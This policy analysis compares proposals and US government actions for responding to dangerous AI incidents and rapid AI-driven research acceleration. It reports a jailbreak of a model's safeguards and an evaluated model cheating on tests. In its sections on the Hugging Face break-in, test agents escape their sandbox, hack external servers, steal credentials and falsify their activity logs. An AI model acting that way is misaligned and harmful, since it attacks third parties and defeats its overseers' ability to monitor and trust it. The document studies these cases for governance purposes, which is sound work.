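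*Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*, 2026), suggests that better monitoring may not be enough. In the model, two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. If neither trusts the other to behave rationally, both race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, they almost always stop. With intermediate trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster monitoring removes this problem. The model leaves out disagreement between companies about how dangerous the technology is, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a verification system that only partly works.

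Companies have voluntarily moved some resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September through hiring and transfers, and grew faster after the Hugging Face breach. This is some evidence that a frightened company will reallocate staff, but not that it will slow its most valuable research, which could have grown just as quickly.

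IFP says the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits within the United States today, but it doesn't name a law, and it treats the FRONTIER Act's suspension power as outside its scope. As published, the plan would probably last only as long as the leading companies wanted it to. A power like the FRONTIER Act's would be the obvious backup, though Congress would have to tie it to the thresholds.

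In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are less worried about the US acting alone. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. IFP cites some support for this, an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers would add about seven months to the American lead. But Chinese companies would still make progress on their own, so a long enough American slowdown would let them catch up.

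### Indicators and a planned pause in other proposals

IFP took many of its ideas about measurement from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Saif Khan helped write both the paper and IFP's plan. Toner and colleagues sort AI research into four kinds of work, roughly from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting research strategy. Tests exist for engineering and experiments, but the CSET group knew of none for ideas or strategy. Clear evidence about the hardest work might therefore arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest watching how quickly AI systems progress from one kind of work to the next.

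They also list signs from inside companies, such as the share of computing power used for AI-designed experiments, the gap between internal and public models, and researchers' own impressions. These signs reflect real use but may lag behind events. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass plans" for rapid improvement but do not write one, and their workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

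The groups also disagree about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Some CSET participants warned that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded in informal conversations with officials. IFP recommends voluntary publication of these indicators and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. OpenAI would make publication compulsory.

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a panel of experts use technical tests and economic data to decide when a dangerous acceleration has begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made that decision, and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates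 would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and the protection of democracy, among other subjects.

Using a panel makes it easier to weigh conflicting evidence, such as METR's wide range, than using a fixed number. The advance promise also gives the threshold a definite consequence, which IFP's threshold lacks. But MacAskill doesn't identify a law that would let the government stop its companies for a month. He also concedes that the convention would help little if the acceleration took days or weeks, though he considers this very unlikely and suggests scheduling the pause to begin as soon as the panel decides.

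The length of the American lead also matters. At the ordinary speed of research, a one-month pause would use up one month of an eight-month lead. A rival that kept doing research at ten times that speed could overtake the United States within the month. MacAskill describes the plan as a high-level sketch and doesn't intend to develop it further. A reader of Forethought's proposal raised the opposite problem, that the panel might declare an acceleration when progress wasn't exploding.

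### Reception

Clark, who had already backed managing the pace of AI, welcomed the IFP plan. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal and few instruments, and thought the proposals would supply some of the missing parts. Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, published the authors' two-part summary and wrote that he generally trusts IFP's judgment, but he had not himself taken a position on managing the pace of AI.

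One of his readers objected that extending the American lead seems to contradict the aim of shifting effort away from ever more capable models. Most of IFP's measures for extending the lead would slow China by restricting chips and preventing theft, which doesn't require American companies to speed up. Its proposals for more electricity and data centers are harder to defend against this objection. Fist and colleagues say that companies with a longer lead could move computing power to safety research and wider use of AI, but the plan wouldn't stop them from using that computing power to automate more of their own research.

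## What the US executive branch has adopted

Most of the plans above call for something from the executive branch, such as a reporting office, a set of thresholds or a power to stop a model. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has acted on incident response, testing before release and outside audits, but almost always through voluntary measures. The main exception came in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter based on export rules led Anthropic to take its new model, Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide.

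| Measure | What it creates | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tasks in incident response, without a trigger or rungs | Federal agencies |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | A trigger for voluntary government testing | Federal agencies; developers can decline |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12, 2026 | One rung, a license requirement for two models | Anthropic |
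| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A line of contact between governments | No company |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Promises that resemble standing duties | Six companies, though not legally |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4, 2026 | A report due within 120 days | The officials who run it |
| Justice Department task force, October 13, 2026 | Coordination of investigations and prosecutions | Justice Department staff |

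### Incident response in the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan treats AI incidents mainly as a cybersecurity issue. Besides NIST's work on response teams, it calls for CISA to revise its incident playbooks to cover AI systems and for Homeland Security to set up a center where critical industries can share information about AI threats. The revised playbooks would partly meet the call Wasil and colleagues made a year earlier for written response plans.

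All these tasks fall to agencies, and the plan names no event or test result that would start a response.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order asking developers for access to their best models 90 days before release. He called off the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

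He signed the shorter version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The public might get the model later than these partners.

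The NSA's decision triggers only an invitation to the company to take part in a review. Officials who found something alarming could ask the company to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require it. The threshold measures only cyber abilities, so a model that made its developer's research ten times faster would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The review would also miss a model that a company used only internally, as would other reviews tied to a release.

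The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This does not ban licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under export law ten days later without violating the order.

A less noticed provision sets up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. It closely resembles the example in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, where CISA uses a newly capable model to find flaws before attackers do, though the similarity doesn't prove that the memo influenced the order. The clearest evidence of outside influence is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the company working closely with several agencies over ten weeks as they developed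 the approach.

Officials had until August 1 to design the testing framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials reviewed a draft with companies on August 4 and did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, which outsiders need to see to judge whether officials are testing for the right dangers.

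### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected cyberdefense partners. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first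 time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said it didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

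Anthropic's tests are relevant evidence, but the company had an interest in the result, and the government didn't publish its evaluation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the weakness.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious activity. The last promise resembles incident reporting, which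 Congress hasn't made compulsory.

Testing before release had not prevented this. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others for thousands of hours to probe Fable 5's safeguards, but another company found the weakness within three days of the launch. A plan that relies on a 30-day review would therefore also need a way to act on weaknesses found later.

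### An export rule as a halt order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for restricting foreigners of every nationality.

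It is also unclear whether someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it. But a Fable 5 user never receives the model's weights or code, and the Bureau had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export.

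Commerce might reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on foreigners inside the United States exempts that version. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the letter.

The letter was a very fast emergency measure. Kessler testified that it had no interagency review and needed none, so the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it. Skipping that review also left out the people most likely to ask whether weaker models could do the same thing. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Secretary to make a finding, and a provisional order would lapse within 45 days.

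The letter was also poorly suited to limiting rapid capability gain. It may have slowed Anthropic's own research by restricting the company's foreign employees, including those in the United States, but its American staff could legally have kept using both models to build the next one.

Kessler told the committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary process. This makes the June order less voluntary in practice than on paper. OpenAI, for example, showed officials GPT-5.6 early and, at their request, first released it to a small group of partners. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

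Anthropic had a related complaint, that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, should make them act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it allow?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
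- How easily can someone else find it?

Officials could use a scale like this to decide when to respond to misuse, but they would have to check the scores themselves. Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique implies a low score on the first question, the point on which Anthropic and Commerce disagreed.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three layers.

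The first layer includes training, which the June order leaves out, and the third resembles the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The accord would not require an auditor who found that a model was hiding its actions to tell the government, and it sets no result at which a company must stop.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead and "police yourselves".

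### The president's reasons

Trump's main argument against mandatory controls is that they could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The June order says "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle the industry's innovation. Trump has also said that companies should police themselves and called warnings about AI a "hoax" spread by "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

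The argument about China deserves the most weight, since a slow or badly run licensing office could delay American models while Chinese companies continued releasing theirs. But the administration's approach kept a leading American model from its customers for almost three weeks, with no warning and no published standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. A law with a clear test and a deadline might have disrupted the company less. But it would also apply to developers whose models caused no concern, and Trump may reasonably see the occasional letter as the smaller burden.

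### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so a warning could reach the president quickly.

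None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, which houses CAISI, or Homeland Security, which houses CISA. Plans proposed outside government assign most of the work to these two departments. Kupor could be more useful than his title suggests, because his office oversees the federal hiring rules that make it hard to bring in AI experts during a crisis.

The Justice Department's task force, announced on November 5, is the department's main contact with the Force. According to the National Law Review (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, set enforcement priorities and advise on legislation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges, which could slow them down. Its work mostly concerns people who misuse or steal AI, so it would have little to do if a company lost control of a model.

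The incident channel with China could help if an escaped model reached Chinese servers, because American officials would know whom to contact. But the channel by itself doesn't oblige either government to shut anything down.

In his public remarks, Clayton has put competition with China first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The part of his assignment closest to emergency planning is a review of how companies and agencies report AI breaches and other incidents, and of how the government could respond better with its existing powers (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters). Better reporting would help, but officials lack a clear power to stop a training run, and a review limited to existing powers can't create one.

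## Triggers, rungs and agencies compared on one incident and one scenario

Clayton's review of incident reporting will have to settle which events companies should report, and the proposals published since 2023 disagree about that. Between them, the proposals use six kinds of evidence to trigger a response, and many combine several. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies have duties, and an official's finding to decide when to suspend a model.

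| Trigger | Example | When it can start a response |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute or cost | SB 53's 10²⁶ operations | Before or during training |
| Company revenue | The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million | After a year of sales |
| Tested capability | An 80% benchmark score in the Center for AI Policy's bill | When someone runs the test |
| Measured speed-up of AI research | Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling of pace | After enough time to see a trend |
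| Harm or incident | A loss of control that injures someone, under SB 53 | After the event |
| Official judgment | The Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5 | Whenever an official decides to act |

### Computing power and revenue

Before training begins, a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, so this trigger can come earliest. Officials would mostly have to trust the developer's figure, because the verification methods that IFP describes are immature.

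A bigger problem is that a dangerous model may need less computing than the threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act partly addressed this. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), it also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its answers, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause, so a developer could distill a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations under the act for the new model.

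According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to check from a company's accounts, but a company that spends billions on research before it sells much would not count as a large developer.

Officials can use both figures to decide which companies to watch, but neither figure changes on the day a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI would have met both tests in July 2026 and in any quieter month that year.

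### Three readings of one model

Tests of capability are closer to the danger but much harder to read. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited flaws in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited. METR got three answers, depending on how it counted the cheating:

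| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law required a review at 40 hours, about one working week, the model would fall below that threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work, so it hardly limits the estimate.

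METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgment. A law with a 40-hour threshold would require expert judgment too, because someone would have to decide how to count the cheating.

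METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal team had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. A government tester would need the right to report such conclusions without the company's permission.

METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. A trigger that depends on observed misbehavior could therefore stop working as models improve.

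### The speed of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an official would need an independent check before relying on them.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work doesn't convert easily into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times faster. By the same calculation, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times faster. Yet METR estimated in its November investigation that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. One likely reason is that AI also speeds up work that people lead, which this share leaves out.

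Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling is better because it measures the result, although METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times was too wide to show whether the test had been met. This uncertainty would matter much less for a larger speed-up. If the range were proportionally as wide, a true tenfold speed-up would produce estimates between about 6.5 and 15, all far above a threshold of two or three.

Officials with METR's level of access could therefore probably recognize a tenfold acceleration using the methods of 2026. They would struggle to recognize a twofold acceleration, even though they would have more time to act at that point. Requiring a "sustained" rate also delays the response, and the delay does the most harm when research is fastest.

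### Harm, incidents and judgment

Officials can count deaths, but only after the harm has occurred. Property damage is harder to measure when an intruder copies code and passwords without destroying anything. Definitions that don't require harm avoid these problems but depend on terms such as "deception" and "loss of control". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company often needs an investigation to establish these, but a report is meant to provide the information that an investigation needs.

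An official can judge quickly and consider any evidence, including secret intelligence. But as the letter on Fable 5 showed, outsiders may have no way to check whether the judgment is sound.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They had left their isolated test environment and were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

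Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, in OpenAI's systems.

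The companies learned what had happened in stages:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- **June:** An alert did not lead OpenAI to stop the evaluation.
- **July 11 weekend:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* recounts.
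- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).
- **July 19:** OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems and began cancelling the credentials the agents had taken.
- **July 20:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realized that the two incidents were the same. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives both dates.
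- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers.
- **August 26:** OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published technical reports.

The outside reports cannot show whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the May warning. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

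### Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act required disclosure

Nobody was hurt, so the break-in could be reportable under SB 53 only as deception by a model against its developer.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports gave strong evidence that they had, since agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI either, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes only deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception.

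A duty to report requires that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and the break-in was far removed from mass casualties. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. But the law doesn't specify how much the risk has to rise or how to measure it.

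On August 10, 16 days before the technical reports came out, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The state's position is therefore that SB 53 did not require a report, which is probably the better reading but is open to dispute. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws and may not settle the question. Even if SB 53 did require a report, such reports are confidential, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell the public.

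The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The amended version defines incidents in the same words as SB 53, so it would raise the same dispute. The version the legislature first passed was broader. According to Willkie's summary, a safety incident included any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that version, OpenAI would still have had to judge the risk, but whether the agents were honest would not have mattered.

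The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered it

Lieu and Moran cited the break-in when they announced their bill, but they did not write it in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the break-in.

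A company could raise three objections to an order under the bill:

- **The incident happened in a test.** The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still working on OpenAI's evaluation.
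- **One model was not on offer to anyone.** That puts the unreleased model outside the bill.
- **The other model was too new.** OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in 2026, so that model had no revenue in the previous calendar year. This objection works only if the revenue test applies to each system separately.

Broadband Breakfast is therefore right to question whether the bill as introduced would cover an incident like this one. An order would also have come too late to stop the attack, which Hugging Face had already ended. It could still have required OpenAI to preserve the models and their activity records and to keep GPT-5.6 Sol offline during an investigation.

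### Both cases under each plan

The second case is the scenario Wasil and colleagues imagined, without the deception and ignored warnings. A large American company's unreleased model makes the company's research ten times faster. The model follows instructions, nobody steals it and nobody is hurt.

The table assumes that each plan was in force when the case occurred and that whoever acts has the relevant facts. If the table gives no time for a plan, that plan sets none that would apply.

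| Plan | Who acts | Hugging Face break-in | Tenfold research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cyber severity scale | FBI and CISA | Yes, probably level 1 or 2, with routine help | No |
| Gladstone's plan | Task force, later FAISA | A warning sign; contingency plan | A warning sign; contingency plan |
| Center for AI Policy's bill | FAISA, then the president | Possibly; emergency suspension | Yes, if abilities depart from the permit forecast; report and possible halt |
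| Wasil and colleagues | New preparedness office and the president | Possibly, but no written trigger | Yes; halt within 48 hours |
| Federation of American Scientists | New Commerce office, then a lead agency | Yes; report and defensive measures | Yes; report and defensive measures |
| Egan and colleagues | White House-led group | Depends on playbooks still to be written | Depends on playbooks still to be written |
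| Somani and colleagues | Developer, with government support | Yes; containment | No, because control is intact |
| Apollo's playbook | None named | A Deviation, with no set response | No trigger; standing limits on AI used for research |
| Gruetzemacher | Developer | Yes, probably Class 0; isolation | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (China) | Developer, reporting to the state | Yes; restrict the model | Only if the developer's policy has a threshold for it |
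| Britain's 2004 Act | Ministers | Probably not | Probably not |
| Truby | UN coordinator | Probably not, since one country could cope | Only if the home government could not cope |
| Chatham House | National governments | Depends on agreed red lines; automatic | Depends on agreed red lines; automatic |
| EU code of practice | Developer, reporting to the EU | Uncertain for the unreleased model; five days | No report; the developer's forecast may give warning |
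| MAIM | A rival state | No | Yes, if no people are involved; sabotage once spies notice |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office | No, according to the state; otherwise a report in 15 days | No incident report; risk summary every three months |
| RAISE Act | Office in New York's financial regulator | Disputed; report in 72 hours | No incident report; risk summary every three months |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer and attorney general | Probably; report in 72 hours | Only if the developer's own protocol requires a shutdown |
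| California's November proposals | State officials | Probably; report in 48 hours | Possibly; cap on self-improvement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Doubtful; report in 15 days, then an order | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Probably; report in 72 hours, possible suspension | Possibly; suspension if Commerce finds a catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | No; testing before release | No; testing before release |
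| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New AI department | Pause already in force | Pause already in force |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, as adviser | Unclear for an unreleased model; report | Yes; company shares measurements |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps through a court | No incident report, because nobody was hurt | Risk report within six months; possible block on release |
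| Amodei's speed limit | An agency | No | Yes; wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps build others |
| IFP | CAISI, as adviser | Only above a set amount of harm | Yes, once officials set a threshold; voluntary shift of chips |
| MacAskill | Expert panel, then the US government | No | Yes; one-month pause |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA | No | Only for hacking ability; up to 30 days' access before release |
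| Export-control letter | Commerce | Possibly, within days; license for foreign users | Possibly, within days; license for foreign users |
| White House accord | Company's board | No set step | No set step |

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the break-in. His claim is plausible for the reporting requirement, because the bill did not make deception a condition. OpenAI's own protocol would have determined whether it had to shut anything down.

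### Acting before anyone is hurt

Faster reporting deadlines would not have changed much in July. If SB 53 had applied from July 19, when OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems, its 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on August 3. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22, the day after OpenAI told the public.

The deadlines would have mattered much more if the late May signal had counted as an incident. A 72-hour report would have reached officials around the beginning of June and a 15-day report by mid-June, leaving about a month or more before the attack. Arnold and Llerena propose rules under which such a signal could count. Companies would report events that are unexpected, suggest advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or reveal a security failure. Agents reaching the internet from a sealed test could qualify on all three grounds, without anyone first having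 to prove deception.

A wider rule would also produce more reports, and a state office might not have the staff to investigate the more than 80 losses of control that Bonta's complaint attributes to OpenAI alone. Arnold and Llerena would give officials the power to investigate. They would also keep the first notice short and let the company send details after dealing with the problem, which seems a sensible compromise.

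Wasil and colleagues' resident inspectors, the FRONTIER Act's assessors and Amodei's embedded evaluators would all have had a chance to see the May signal, even without an incident rule. But access is not enough. OpenAI's monitoring surfaced misbehavior before the break-in, and the company shared some incidents with METR, which called this a reassuring sign in its June 26 post. The attack began about two weeks later. OpenAI's team had seen the agents reach the internet, and an alert followed, but the test continued. An inspector who noticed the same thing would need to be able to pause the test or quickly reach someone who could.

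For the tenfold case, the earliest trigger is the forecast in the Center for AI Policy's training permit. A developer that correctly predicted a tenfold speed-up might never trigger it, though the judges could refuse the permit. Amodei's waiting period would apply whether or not anyone predicted the improvement, but neither it nor the permit is law.

Without something like the AI Incident Reporting Act, the first official notice might be the risk summary that SB 53 requires from a large developer, normally every three months. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state, whereas New York's office would have to agree to it. Even three months would be a very long time at a tenfold pace.

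### Powers that nobody holds

The proposals that respond most directly to the tenfold case tend to have the least legal support. The halt proposed by Wasil and colleagues, MacAskill's pause and IFP's shift of chips all lack a law that would make a company comply. Gruetzemacher's steps for an escaped system lack an agency as well.

The two House bills have the opposite weakness, because they create powers and penalties but don't list acceleration as a reason to act. If Commerce tried to suspend the tenfold model under the FRONTIER Act, the company could reply that the model had followed every instruction. Congress could combine the two approaches by adding a measured speed-up to the grounds for temporary suspension. Given METR's range, a low threshold for mandatory review and a much higher one for suspension would be safer.

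The export-control letter is the only measure already in force that could be used within days in either case. But a license requirement for foreign users would barely slow the tenfold research, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from running another test.

### Competing lead agencies

If Congress had passed both House bills without overriding the state laws, and all four laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to Homeland Security, Commerce, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would remove the two state reporting requirements, but Homeland Security and Commerce could still reach different conclusions about the same models.

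CISA would be the natural lead for the Hugging Face incident but has much less to offer in the tenfold case, where there is no victim and the main question is what the model can do. CAISI is better placed to answer that, so the proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, IFP and the FRONTIER Act to put Commerce at the center are probably right for that case. The NSA, which takes the lead under the June executive order, would have no special advantage in measuring the speed of research. Splitting the lead by type of threat would work only if someone could quickly decide which type an incident was, and RAND's players often couldn't.

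Disagreements about which agency should lead also affect who can combine the evidence. By July 16 Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew that its agents had been reaching the internet, but did not link them to Hugging Face until July 20. An office with both companies' information might have made the connection several days earlier. SB 53 already lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have told California's emergency office as well as law enforcement. The office may review such reports but doesn't have to, and on the state's reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to tell it what its agents had done.

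## Objections to emergency powers over AI

Civil-liberties and free-market critics worry mainly that a power to halt a frontier model would pass to every later official in the same post, including careless or vindictive ones. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that officials would use an emergency power too late. Courts have ruled on several emergency and national security measures in 2026, and those rulings provide some evidence for testing these worries.

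### Emergencies that don't end

The argument from history has three premises:

1. It is very hard to end a declared emergency against the president's wishes.
2. Presidents use emergency powers for aims that have little to do with an emergency.
3. A halt order for AI would work like the emergency powers that already exist.

If all three hold, an AI emergency would probably outlast the danger and become a tool of ordinary policy.

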